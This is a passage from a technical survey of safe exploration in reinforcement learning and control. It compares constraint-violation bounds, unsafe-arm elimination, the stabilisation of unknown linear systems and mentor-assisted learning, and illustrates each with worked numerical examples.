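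The algorithm also requires c⁰ as an input. It is odd to know this value without having the policy, but a manufacturer might, for example, state that a skilled operator can keep the robot's cost at 0.2 but not supply a controller that does so. The leading term of the regret bound is the same as for OptPess-LP. According to these bounds, a known safe policy eliminates violations but does not speed up learning in long runs.

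The theorem limits net violation, so it does not rule out harmful episodes late in the run. The tightening produces cautious episodes, which can offset harmful ones in the net total.

*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to a learner that doesn't know the budget either, such as a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws. The learner's regret and violation are of order √T, but the measure of violation also lets cautious episodes cancel harmful ones.

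### Violations that cannot cancel

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) shows that cancellation happens in practice. Algorithms that penalize unsafe behavior with an adjustable weight tend to oscillate. The weight rises while the policy is unsafe, until the policy becomes too cautious, and then falls until the policy is unsafe again. On a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, a standard algorithm of this type kept violating the constraint as training went on, even though its average error shrank.

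Müller and colleagues add two terms to the objective, one that rewards randomness in the policy and one that pulls the Lagrange multiplier towards zero. These terms damp the oscillations, so the policy itself converges, not just its average over time. The positive violation over K episodes is then at most of order K^0.93. Methods that solve a linear program in each episode, such as OptCMDP, achieve order √K, but Müller and colleagues wanted a result for Lagrangian methods because most large-scale safe reinforcement learning uses them.

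If the total positive violation is at most B, at most B/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. Ignoring constants, a bound of √K over K = 1 million episodes allows 10,000 of them to exceed the budget by 0.1. A bound of K^0.93 would allow 3.8 million, which is more than the number of episodes, so it gives no information about a run of that length. Halving the average violation takes four times as many episodes under the first bound and about 20,000 times as many under the second. With settings chosen by experiment, the algorithm did better than its theorem suggests.

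Müller and colleagues say their algorithm needs no prior knowledge of the constrained MDP. But the settings in their theorem depend on the safety margin of the safest policy, so a user who wants the guarantee has to know something about that margin.

### Finding a safe policy first

Stradi and colleagues remove this requirement and still bound the positive violation by a constant. Their algorithm, CV-OPS, assumes only that a strictly safe policy exists. It works in two phases:

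- **Search.** The learner ignores reward and looks for a policy with low cost. One algorithm proposes policies, while another identifies the constraint they violate most. The search ends when the measured costs are far enough below the budget that chance cannot explain the difference. The learner then picks a policy at random from those it ran during the search, and treats this mixture as its safe policy.
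- **Safe learning.** The learner gives this policy and an estimate of its margin to S-OPS, an algorithm for learners with a known safe policy. S-OPS stays within the budget by choosing at random between the safe policy and a more ambitious one, like the coin flip in the analysis of OptPess-LP.

With high probability, all violations occur during the search. The parcel robot would spend its first episodes learning to stay away from the ledge, and would start trying to deliver parcels only when it had a policy it could fall back on.

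The bound on the length of the search is proportional to 1/ρ⁴, where ρ is the largest margin any policy can achieve, so halving ρ multiplies the bound by 16. With episodes of 10 steps, ρ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is at least 49 billion episodes, even without the terms for the two search algorithms. As with OptPess-PrimalDual, "constant" means only that the total does not depend on the length of the run.

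| Algorithm | What the user must know | Violation measure | Growth of violation | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of a strictly safe policy | Net | Constant | √K |
| Müller and colleagues | The safety margin, to choose the settings | Positive | K^0.93 | K^0.93 |
| SV-OPS | That a safe policy exists | Positive | √K | √K |
| CV-OPS | That a strictly safe policy exists | Positive | Constant | √K |

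SV-OPS, also from Stradi and colleagues, runs policies that might be safe according to the data so far. It never searches for a fallback, so its violations continue at a decreasing rate.

The choice between SV-OPS and CV-OPS involves a trade-off that no algorithm can avoid. Stradi and colleagues prove that if an algorithm keeps its violation below order √T, there are problems on which its regret is at least of order √T/ρ, where ρ is the margin. This bound is ten times as large with a margin of 0.1 as with a margin of 1. SV-OPS avoids the 1/ρ factor in its regret bound by accepting violations of order √T. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (2022) gives another lower bound, for bandits whose rewards and costs are linear in the action. Even when the best action is far better than its main alternatives, a learner that doesn't know the constraints cannot keep both regret and violations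 below order √T, because it can never locate the edge of the safe region exactly.

### Dropping an arm after its first damage

All these totals measure expected cost, so they don't show how many times damage occurs. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) counts unsafe events directly. After each action, the learner receives a damage signal of 1 if the action caused harm and 0 otherwise. In the strictest version, an arm is unsafe if it has any chance of causing damage.

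The learner starts with all the arms and permanently drops any arm that causes damage. Safe arms never cause damage, so it never drops them. An unsafe arm with damage probability μ lasts 1/μ pulls on average. The expected exposure, meaning the expected number of times the learner pulls an unsafe arm, is therefore at most the sum of 1/μ over all unsafe arms.

| Damage probability of the arm | Expected pulls before the learner drops it | Damage events |
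|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 |
| Total | 112 | 3 |

The learner may thus take 112 risky actions on average but can cause at most three damage events. The least dangerous arm accounts for most of these actions because its danger takes the longest to detect.

The exposure bound holds however the learner chooses among the remaining arms, so it can pursue reward at the same time. Finding all the unsafe arms also requires it to keep trying every arm. If there are ten arms, three of them unsafe as in the table, and the learner picks uniformly among those that remain, the expected time to drop all three is at most

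(1/0.01)·(3 + 7·ln 4) ≈ 1,270 pulls.

With 99% probability, it takes at most about 7,100. By contrast, a learner searching for the arm with the highest average reward must keep returning to inferior arms forever, because no single reward proves that an arm is inferior the way a single damage event proves that an arm is unsafe.

However, the learner cannot tell when it has finished. An arm that has gone 300 pulls without damage could still have a damage probability of 1%. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) acknowledge in an earlier paper on the same method, *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, that their bounds depend on probabilities the user doesn't know.

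The number of damage events also grows with the number of unsafe arms. Three such events may be tolerable, but tuning two controller gains on a 100 by 100 grid involves 10,000 arms. If half are unsafe, the learner could damage the machine 5,000 times. SafeOpt avoids this by using smoothness to rule out settings it has never tried, but it needs a safe seed.

### Allowing some damage

Few real machines have a damage probability of exactly zero, so both papers also cover arms that may cause damage at a rate of up to μ. One damaging event no longer proves that an arm is unsafe, so the learner runs a statistical test on each arm. It drops the arm if the results are at least 1/α times as likely at the limit μ as at a clearly acceptable rate μ − ε. The probability of ever dropping an arm with a damage rate of μ − ε or less is then at most α.

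Suppose μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.01. Each damage event doubles the ratio, and each safe pull multiplies it by 0.947. The learner drops the arm when the ratio reaches 100, which takes at least seven damage events, and more if there are enough safe pulls in between. An arm that causes damage half the time lasts for about 14 pulls and causes about 7 damage events. An arm just over the limit lasts for about 220 pulls and causes about 22. The test eventually finds every unsafe arm, but the limit of one damage event per arm no longer holds.

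A less strict α would shorten the test but make the learner discard more safe arms. The learner may also discard arms with damage rates between 0.05 and 0.1, which are acceptable but not protected by the test.

### When damage comes later

In an MDP, damage can be delayed, as when a robot drives onto an icy ramp and falls a few steps later. Castellano and colleagues therefore learn a barrier function, which records for every state and action whether damage might follow even if the learner then acts as well as possible. The barrier function doesn't depend on the reward, so the learner can find out what is safe separately from what earns reward. Their algorithm identifies all unsafe state-action pairs in a finite expected number of steps.

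A simplified version of the idea marks a state-action pair as unsafe if it causes damage or leads to a state in which every action is already marked. Suppose the ramp has four states with three actions each, every action moves the robot to the next state, and any action in the last state sends it over the edge. The first three falls mark the three actions in the last state. The next three mark the actions in the state before it, and so on. After twelve falls the whole ramp is marked, and the thirteenth marks the action that led onto it. If driving onto the ramp had caused damage immediately, one damaging attempt would have been enough to mark that action.

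Castellano and colleagues confirm that exposure grows with the delay between an unsafe action and its damage. Memory can reduce this exposure. Three falls could be enough for this simplified learner if it stored all its transitions, rechecked them after every fall, and tried a different action in each state on each trip.

In simulations by Castellano and colleagues, learning the barrier first also helped the learner reach a navigation goal sooner, because it stopped wasting time on actions that led to damage. They also extend the method to policies that may cause a limited number of unsafe events in each run. In both versions, they accept that damage during training is unavoidable, since the learner starts with no model and no safe policy.

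### When one damage event is too many

A limit on the number of damage events is useful only if the learner can continue after each one. The damage must be repairable, the learner must notice it, and the repaired machine must behave as it did before. If a fall leaves a hidden crack in the robot's casing, the damage signal stays at 0 and the robot does not eliminate the arm that caused the fall. If repairs weaken the brakes, an arm that used to be safe may become unsafe.

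When these conditions hold, the decision depends on how repair costs compare with later gains. Suppose a safe new route would earn 1 unit more per trip than the old one, and each repair costs 500 units. Three damage events then cost 1,500 units, which the new route recovers in 1,500 trips. That is reasonable for a machine that will run for years, and the early damage matters less the longer it runs.

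If the first damage event destroys the robot, it loses all the reward it would still have earned. Suppose the old route earns 5 units per trip. Over 10,000 trips, a safe new route would earn 10,000 units more than the old one, while a fatal fall on the first trip would lose 50,000. Over 100,000 trips, both figures are ten times as large, so a longer run doesn't make the risk more acceptable. If the new route is either perfectly safe or fatal on the first trip, trying it increases expected reward only if the chance that it is fatal is below one in six. The learner cannot estimate that chance from its own experience, because it gets only one attempt.

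With the ten arms described above, a learner that picks uniformly at random has a 6.1% chance of damage on each pull, so its first damage event comes after about 16 pulls on average. If that event is fatal, the upper bound of three damage events makes no difference.

An operator with 100 identical robots that share their data is in a better position. If the robots test arms one at a time, each of the three unsafe arms destroys at most one robot, and the other 97 then avoid those arms. This approach makes sense if the only losses are robots that the operator can afford to replace, but not if a falling robot could land on someone.

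## Unknown linear systems with no stabilising controller

An operator who isn't sure about a route can leave the parcel robot at its dock. But some machines tip over, drift away or overheat unless something keeps correcting them, so doing nothing is also dangerous, and the danger grows while the learner gathers data.

Control theorists often study this problem using a linear system:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t).

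The state x is a list of n numbers, such as positions and speeds relative to a target. The learner chooses the input u, and w is noise. The matrix A describes how the system moves by itself, and B describes how the inputs affect it. The learner doesn't know A or B.

A stabilising controller is a rule u = K·x for which every eigenvalue of A + BK has magnitude less than 1. The effect of each disturbance then fades, so the state stays bounded if the noise is bounded. This is weaker than having a backup controller with an invariant set inside the constraint, because a bounded state can still violate the constraint.

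Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, observe that nearly all methods for learning to control unknown linear systems need some prior knowledge, usually a stabilising controller. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, say that researchers assume one to simplify their analysis. With such a controller running, the learner can add small test inputs and collect data indefinitely.

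The assumption is still standard. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (2026) requires that the system be stable under zero input and satisfy its constraints with a margin. If the system is unstable, an engineer with a suitable controller K can meet this condition by keeping K running and adding the learner's inputs to it. The learner then faces a stable system with the matrix A + BK, but the engineer must have K before learning starts.

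### A state that doubles

Suppose the state is a single number that doubles at every step unless the learner intervenes:

x(t+1) = 2·x(t) + b·u(t).

If the learner knows that b = 1, the input u = −2x brings the state to zero in one step. If it first spends ten steps without control, the state grows by a factor of 1,024, and if it spends twenty, by a factor of about a million. With a growth factor of 1.1 per step, ten steps would multiply the state by only 2.6. How much the state grows during learning therefore depends on both the growth factor and the time it takes to learn.

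Now suppose b is either 1 or −1, and the learner doesn't know which. The input u = −2x takes the state to 0 if b = 1 and to 4x if b = −1. Any nonzero input will, in one of the two cases, push the state further from 0 than doing nothing would, but the learner learns nothing about b from a zero input. The robot with an untested route faced a similar dilemma, but it could stay on its old route.

A limit on the state creates a deadline for learning the sign of b. Suppose x must stay between −10 and 10 and starts at 1. Without control it goes to 2, 4, 8, and 16. If the learner tries an input of 1 when x = 4, the next state is 9 or 7, which reveals the sign of b, and the learner can then bring the state to zero. At x = 8 it is too late to test, so the learner has to guess. Noise brings the deadline forward, because the test input must be large enough for its effect to stand out from the noise.

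### Growth that outpaces learning

The learner has more to find out when the system has more states. Chen and Hazan prove that for every algorithm there is a system on which the start-up cost grows exponentially with the system's size. Their proof uses a random matrix A, and the result holds even with no noise and a separate input for each state, both of which help the learner.

The learner finds out about A only by seeing its effect on particular vectors. At each step it sees the effect on the current state, and the proof assumes it also learns the effect on the current input. If the state has 800 dimensions, then after 100 steps the learner knows what A does in at most 200 directions. In the remaining directions the effect of A is still random, so the learner can't choose an input to cancel it. With high probability, the squared size of the part of the state in unexplored directions at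 least doubles at every step. After 100 steps it is at least 2⁹⁹, or about 6×10²⁹, whereas a controller that knew A would have brought the state to zero in one step.

Chen and Hazan also present an algorithm whose start-up cost is close to this lower bound. It sends one large pulse through each input, pausing between pulses to observe the response. Each pulse must be large enough for its effect to dominate the noise and the effects of earlier pulses, so the pulses grow exponentially. The algorithm then computes a stabilising controller and brings the state back down.

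The learner incurs this loss only once, so its average regret still approaches zero as the run gets longer. But the theorem does not bound the state, and a real machine would break during the first phase. Chen and Hazan leave open whether an algorithm could achieve the same regret without exponentially large inputs.

### Systems that need too many measurements

Finding a stabilising controller can be hard even when the system doesn't grow rapidly. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) studies how many measurements a learner needs to find one for systems that don't explode by themselves.

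Their example is a chain of n states, with the input at one end and the state that needs correcting at the other. Each link passes on only a fraction μ of the signal, and the last link may also reverse its sign. The learner has to find out whether it does, because a controller that stabilises one version fails on the other. This is the same problem as the unknown sign of b, but with a very weak test signal. With ten states and μ = 0.5, an input of 1 changes the far end by only 0.001, while the noise there has a standard deviation of 1.

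Let N be the number of measurements, σ_u² the limit on the average squared input and δ the allowed probability of failure. The learner needs

N·σ_u² ≥ ½·(1/μ)^(2κ−2)·((1−μ)/μ)²·ln(1/(3δ)).

Here κ is the controllability index, the number of steps before an input can influence every state. In the chain, κ = n.

The example relies on noise that affects only the far end. If noise also disturbed the neighbouring state, the learner could infer the sign from the far end's response without using any input. Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether hard examples exist when noise disturbs every state.

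Zeng and colleagues found such examples. They use a similar chain, but its last state grows by a factor of r > 1 at every step, and each link passes on a fraction v. They compare two versions that differ in one number. In one version the input reaches the last state only through the chain, while in the other it also has a tiny direct effect. With r = 3, v = 0.5 and ten states, the direct effect is about 0.002, which is twice as large as the effect through the chain, and it arrives earlier. No single controller of the form u = K·x stabilises both versions, so the learner must tell them apart.

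The table shows the minimum number of measurements for δ = 0.01 with the values of μ, r and v above. The average squared input and the noise variance are both 1.

| Number of states | Unknown sign (Tsiamis and colleagues) | Tiny direct effect (Zeng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 450 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 460,000 | 1.8 million |
| 20 | 480 billion | 1.9 trillion |

In simulations, Zeng and colleagues gave the learner every number except the direct effect, which it estimated by ordinary least squares. The amount of data needed to stabilise the system in 90% of runs still grew exponentially with the number of states.

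Resetting the state to zero every few steps would keep it from growing while the learner collects data. But resets wouldn't reduce the number of measurements needed in this example, because each one gives the same small amount of information about the direct effect wherever the state is. For continuous-time systems, simulations in *On Stochastic Continuous-Time Linear System Identification for Adaptive Stabilization* (2026) suggest that a few long runs can work about as well as many short ones.

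These lower bounds describe the worst systems in a class. Tsiamis and colleagues also prove that the number of measurements needed is at most exponential in κ if every link in the system has at least a minimum strength. Learning is then manageable when inputs reach all the states within a few steps.

A stabilising controller doesn't remove every exponential cost either. For the linear quadratic regulator, a standard problem in which the cost is quadratic in the state and the input, Tsiamis and colleagues show that the long-run regret of any policy can be at least

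2^((κ−1)/2)/(4√n)·√T.

Starting with a stabilising controller keeps the state bounded while the learner gathers data, but some systems are still hard to learn to control well.

### Learning only the unstable directions

Some systems are impractical to stabilise even when the engineer knows them exactly. *A Memory Efficient Unified Algorithm for Online Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Ran-Milo, Assos and Hazan, 2026) considers systems with many unstable directions and few inputs. Suppose a single input has to control 20 directions with different growth factors, all at least 2. Any input sequence that brings the state to zero must then include inputs that differ in size by a factor of at least 830. With 40 directions, the factor is about 2.8 million, a far wider range than most motors can deliver accurately.

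A more promising case is a large system with only a few unstable directions. *Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, 2024) presents an algorithm for this case, LTS₀-N. It learns only the k unstable directions, because the state decays along the stable ones without control.

The algorithm finds the unstable directions by letting them grow. Suppose one part of the state doubles at each step and another halves. If they start out equal, the first is about a million times larger after ten steps, so the state points almost exactly in the unstable direction. LTS₀-N uses this in four stages:

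1. **Find the directions.** It runs the system without input and finds the k directions that account for most of the state's movement.
2. **Learn the growth.** It uses the same data to estimate how the state evolves within those k directions.
3. **Test the inputs.** It sends one pulse through each input, in proportion to the current size of the state, and measures the effect on the unstable part a few steps later.
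4. **Stabilise.** It designs a controller for the unstable part and applies it once every few steps.

The first stage takes on the order of k·log k + log(n − k) steps, plus terms for the number of inputs and for how close the growth factors are to each other. Because n appears only inside a logarithm, adding stable states barely lengthens this stage. For a system with 128 states and a growth factor of 2, running without control for 128 steps would multiply the state by about 3×10³⁸. If 20 steps were enough, the state would be multiplied by about a million.

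This doesn't contradict Chen and Hazan's lower bound. About 97.5% of the eigenvalues of their random matrices have magnitude greater than 1, so almost every direction is unstable and few can be ignored.

Zhang and colleagues tested LTS₀-N on a simulated system with 128 states, four unstable directions and three inputs. It stabilised the system in far fewer steps than Chen and Hazan's algorithm and a classical adaptive controller, both of which had to learn the whole system first.

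The theorem assumes that the learner knows k, or an upper limit on it, and that all the eigenvalues are distinct. It also requires the fastest growth factor multiplied by the slowest decay factor to be less than 1. So if one stable direction shrinks by only 10% per step, no unstable direction may grow by more than about 11%. If the growth factors are very close together, the bound on the state can grow exponentially with k².

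LTS₀-N doesn't need a stabilising controller, but it doesn't provide safe exploration. It deliberately leaves an unstable system alone at first, and growth by a factor of a million would destroy most machines. Ran-Milo and colleagues developed a predictor for systems with few unstable directions, but its guarantee assumes that something already keeps the outputs bounded. Their example is a pilot flying an unstable helicopter while the program learns.

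### How much a learner must know to respect a hard limit

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, ask what a learner must know to keep the state within fixed limits from the start. They study a system with one state and one input,

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t),

and require the expected next position, a·x + b·u, to stay within the limits at every step with high probability. If a and b could be anything, no algorithm could guarantee this, as the sequel, *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator: √T-Regret* (2025), points out. As soon as noise moves the system away from zero, any input will be wrong for some values of a and b.

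Suppose a drone's expected position must stay within 1 metre of a target, gusts move it by up to 0.5 metres, and b = 1 is known. The drone can then be up to 1.5 metres from the target. A learner that estimates a as â can use the input u = −â·x, which makes the expected next position (a − â)·x. This position is within 1 metre of the target if the estimate is off by no more than 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

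If the learner knows only that a is between 0 and 8, it may fail on its second move. The drone starts at zero, where a has no effect, so the learner finds out nothing about a from the first step. If gusts are spread evenly over their range, that step leaves the drone more than 0.25 metres from zero half the time. At 0.3 metres, a·x could be anything from 0 to 2.4 metres. The permitted range is 2 metres wide, so no input is safe for every possible value of a.

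Schiffer and Janson assume that the learner has an initial controller and ranges for a and b. This controller must keep the expected next position within the limits, by a small margin, from any position that the noise is likely to produce. The learner uses the margin for small random test inputs. The margin shrinks towards zero as the planned run gets longer. Without it, the assumption would amount to knowing one safe controller.

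They compare this assumption with feasibility, which means that some controller, possibly one that adapts to the data, is safe for all the values of a and b that the learner considers possible. No algorithm could succeed without feasibility. The assumption is only slightly stronger, because it also requires that the learner know which controller that is and that the controller tolerate small test inputs. A known safe controller is therefore close to the least a learner can start with in this setting. This argument is partly informal, and the theorems cover only one-dimensional systems.

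Given this information, the regret grows like T^(2/3), or like √T if the noise is often large enough to carry the system from one limit to the other. Stronger noise helps because it forces the learner to keep correcting the position near the limits, and the learner can estimate a and b from these corrections without extra test inputs.

### Safety from the most recent measurements

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, guarantee safety without a stabilising policy and with almost no data. Their system, which can be nonlinear, runs in continuous time:

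dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u.

The function f, which describes how the system moves by itself, is completely unknown. The learner knows a barrier function φ(x), which is positive in safe states and falls to zero at the boundary.

They first prove that the current state alone is not enough, even if the learner knows g, because at the boundary f might push the system outward faster than the chosen input pushes it back. But any recent history, however short, is enough. The system's velocity a moment ago was f(x) + g(x)·u_last, where u_last was the input at that moment. Because f(x) and g(x) have barely changed since then, the learner can work out how to change the velocity without knowing f.

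Suppose a water tank has an unknown leak and the level must not fall below a certain mark. Near the mark, the level is falling by 3 centimetres per minute. Each extra unit of pump power is known to increase the level's rate of change by between 0.5 and 2 centimetres per minute. To make the level rise by at least 1 centimetre per minute, the controller must increase the rate by at least 4 centimetres per minute. It therefore adds 8 units, which is enough even if each unit contributes only 0.5, and it doesn't have to estimate the leak. If the level starts 5 centimetres too low, the same rule brings it back to the mark within five minutes.

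In simulation, the method kept an unstable one-dimensional system safe from the start, whereas several adaptive methods had to gather data first. Ray and colleagues also combined it with a reinforcement learning algorithm for steering a simulated vehicle. The learner never violated the constraint during training and learned about as quickly as two methods that violated it.

In place of a stabilising policy, the method assumes:

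- **Known directions and signs.** The learner must know which way each input pushes the system and have upper and lower limits on how strongly. Ray and colleagues argue that this often follows from the mechanics, since a bicycle turns left when its rider steers left. This rules out the unknown sign that caused the trouble in the doubling example.
- **Full control of the velocity.** There must be at least as many independent inputs as states. A van described by its position and speed fails this condition, because its brakes change its speed but can't immediately change its direction of travel.
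- **Unlimited inputs.** If the leak is larger than the pump's capacity, the tank empties. Starting the correction earlier helps only if the pump is strong enough.
- **Continuous, noise-free measurements.** If each reading of the water level can be off by 1 millimetre and the readings are one second apart, the estimated rate can be off by 12 centimetres per minute, four times the actual rate in the example. Ray and colleagues leave noise and discrete time steps to future work.

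The first two assumptions, together with unlimited inputs, rule out delayed danger, so the controller can wait until the boundary is close before acting.

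## Asking a mentor instead of starting from a safe policy

The water-tank controller works because someone specified which way the pump pushes. A learner without such knowledge may still be able to ask for help while it learns. Suppose it has no safe policy, nobody resets it and some of its mistakes are permanent, but it can ask a mentor to show it which action to take in the current state.

### What happens without help

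In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study a learner that may face any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, including environments that change over time. The learner is asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best it could still get from its current position. This requirement is weak, because a robot at the foot of the ledge meets it by doing as well as it can from there.

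Even so, they prove that such a learner ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. "Incapacitated" means that it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself, like a robot bolted to the floor. Applied to the ledge, the argument for the strongest version of the theorem is:

1. Suppose the robot has driven off the ledge n times and survived. Imagine an environment that matches the real one until the robot does it once more, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
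2. Nothing the robot has seen rules this environment out. A learner that must become optimal in every computable environment therefore has to try again.
3. This holds for every n, so the robot keeps trying for as long as it can. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving forever is zero.

The theorem assumes that the real environment does not already offer near-maximal reward forever. It also does not apply to learners that give up on asymptotic optimality. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward under its beliefs, may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk. This makes it safer, but it may never discover ways to get more reward.

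Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Over time, the probability that it hands over control falls to zero, and its expected future reward becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position.

In tests on a 10-by-10 grid with hidden traps, Mentee's mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. But only its exploration is safe, because Mentee can still generalise badly and walk into a trap when it acts on its own beliefs.

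### Ask constantly or guess

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set a stricter goal in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe for all T rounds is the product of the probabilities of the actions it chooses, and it should come close to the mentor's chance. The learner never observes these probabilities and receives no feedback except the mentor's answers. The number of questions must grow more slowly than T, so that the learner becomes self-sufficient.

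In general, a learner cannot guarantee safety if the number of questions it asks the mentor grows more slowly than T. On some problems, its probability of catastrophe approaches 1 even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof uses inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1 and divides that range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the learner in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the wrong action has an average risk of 0.000025. A learner that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds has no answer for at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong in about half of them, so it takes about 450,000 risky actions. Its chance of surviving them all is roughly e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

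A learner that must gradually stop asking the mentor therefore needs some way to predict the mentor's answers, in addition to a safe policy it can call on at any time.

### When answers carry over

The positive result adds two assumptions. One is local generalisation, which says that the mentor's advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar state:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L·‖s − s′‖.

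Here m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in that state. If L is 0.1 per metre, following the mentor's advice for a state half a metre away changes the risk of catastrophe by at most 5 percentage points.

The other assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate policies and two actions. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates, and is told the correct action after every step, makes at most 10 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates. The Littlestone dimension d generalises this bound to infinite classes.

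Some simple classes have an infinite Littlestone dimension, such as the set of rules "brake if the ledge is closer than c" with c unknown, because an adversary can keep choosing distances near the learner's current guess. Such a class is still learnable if it has a finite VC dimension, another measure of complexity, and states arrive with enough randomness. The smoothness parameter σ measures this randomness. The probability that a state falls in any given region can be at most 1/σ times that region's probability under some fixed distribution.

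Under these assumptions, Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that the gap between the mentor's and the learner's chances of avoiding catastrophe goes to zero as T grows. They left open whether a learner could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions.

### From predicting answers to earning reward

Plaut and colleagues answered that question in 2025 with three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. One example has a million steps, the 1,024 candidate policies, L = 1 and states along a line.

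The first reduction starts with an algorithm that receives the mentor's answer after every step. The new learner asks the mentor at randomly chosen steps, on average k out of T, and updates only on those steps. This multiplies the bound on mistakes by T/k. If T is one million and k = T^(3/4), the learner asks about 32,000 questions on average, and a bound of 10 mistakes rises to 316.

The second reduction limits the risk each mistake adds. Before acting, the learner checks whether the mentor has already chosen the same action in a state within distance ε of the current one. If not, it asks the mentor and follows the answer. By local generalisation, any remaining mistake adds a risk of at most L·ε. With ε = 0.001, the total added risk over the run is at most 0.316. In a run of 10¹² steps, the learner can make up to 10,000 mistakes, but ε falls to one millionth, so the total added risk is at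 most 0.01.

The third reduction uses the same algorithm with a different proof. Regret now compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so if the learner falls off the ledge, the lost reward counts at every later step. The proof splits this regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the learner does reach. A mistake changes the probabilities of the next state by at most L·ε. In the worst case, the changed next state loses one unit of reward at each remaining step, so total regret is at most about T times the total added risk. In the example, this bound is 316,000 out of a possible million.

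The final theorem bounds regret and the number of questions by quantities of order

- regret: L·T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d·log T + 1/σ)
- questions: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·(d + 1/σ + Dⁿ)

where n is the number of dimensions of the state space, d is the VC or Littlestone dimension of the policy class, and D is the distance between the two furthest states the learner visits. (The theorem uses the expected value of Dⁿ, and the 1/σ terms disappear if the Littlestone dimension is finite.) Both bounds grow more slowly than T, so average regret and the share of steps with a question approach zero in longer runs. Plaut and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for MDPs with irreversible dynamics and infinitely many states.

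### The cost of dimensions

The table's second column gives the power of T for a million steps. The third gives the factor Dⁿ, assuming each coordinate lies between 0 and 1 and the learner visits opposite corners. The last gives the run length at which the power of T, divided by T, falls to 0.01.

| Dimensions | Power of T for a million steps | Extra factor for questions | Steps until the average is 0.01 |
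|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 1 | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 2 | 10¹² |
| 5 | 316,000 | 56 | 10²⁴ |
| 10 | 530,000 | 100,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

The number of questions scales with T as regret does, but it can grow much faster than regret with the number of dimensions. For ten dimensions, the bound is 53 billion questions in a run of a million steps, so it doesn't effectively limit the number of questions.

The large exponent comes from having to cover an n-dimensional space with questions, not from irreversibility. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state problems in which every error is recoverable. Recorded data could cover part of the space in advance, but someone would have to collect it safely.

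### Other kinds of help

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) avoids the difficulty that comes with more dimensions by assuming a finite number of states and a finite list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the mentor. The mentor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every state. The learner takes an action itself only if the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis the learner still considers plausible, and otherwise lets the mentor act.

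The mentor must be safe, but it does not have to perform well. If it picks the best action one time in ten, the learner can discover that action and then take it every time, so regret is measured against the best policy rather than the mentor's.

Kosoy discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The bound on regret grows with the ¾ power of this horizon, and the bound on the number of delegations grows with the ¼ power. For a horizon of a million steps, these powers are about 32,000 and 32. Both bounds also grow at least as fast as the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, that factor is 1,000, which pushes the regret bound above the total reward available.

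In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) let the learner specify a policy and receive a sample of what would happen if it followed that policy. This is more like having an accurate simulator than a teacher. For a large class of finite MDPs, regret is of order √T with only about log T simulated steps. However, Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that both bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be, and become linear in T in the worst case.

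*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows almost any environment, as Mentee does, but also protects the learner when it acts alone. The agent collects models of the world, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward among those models. It defers to the mentor when doing so seems likely to earn much more reward, or when every option has a worst-case reward of zero.

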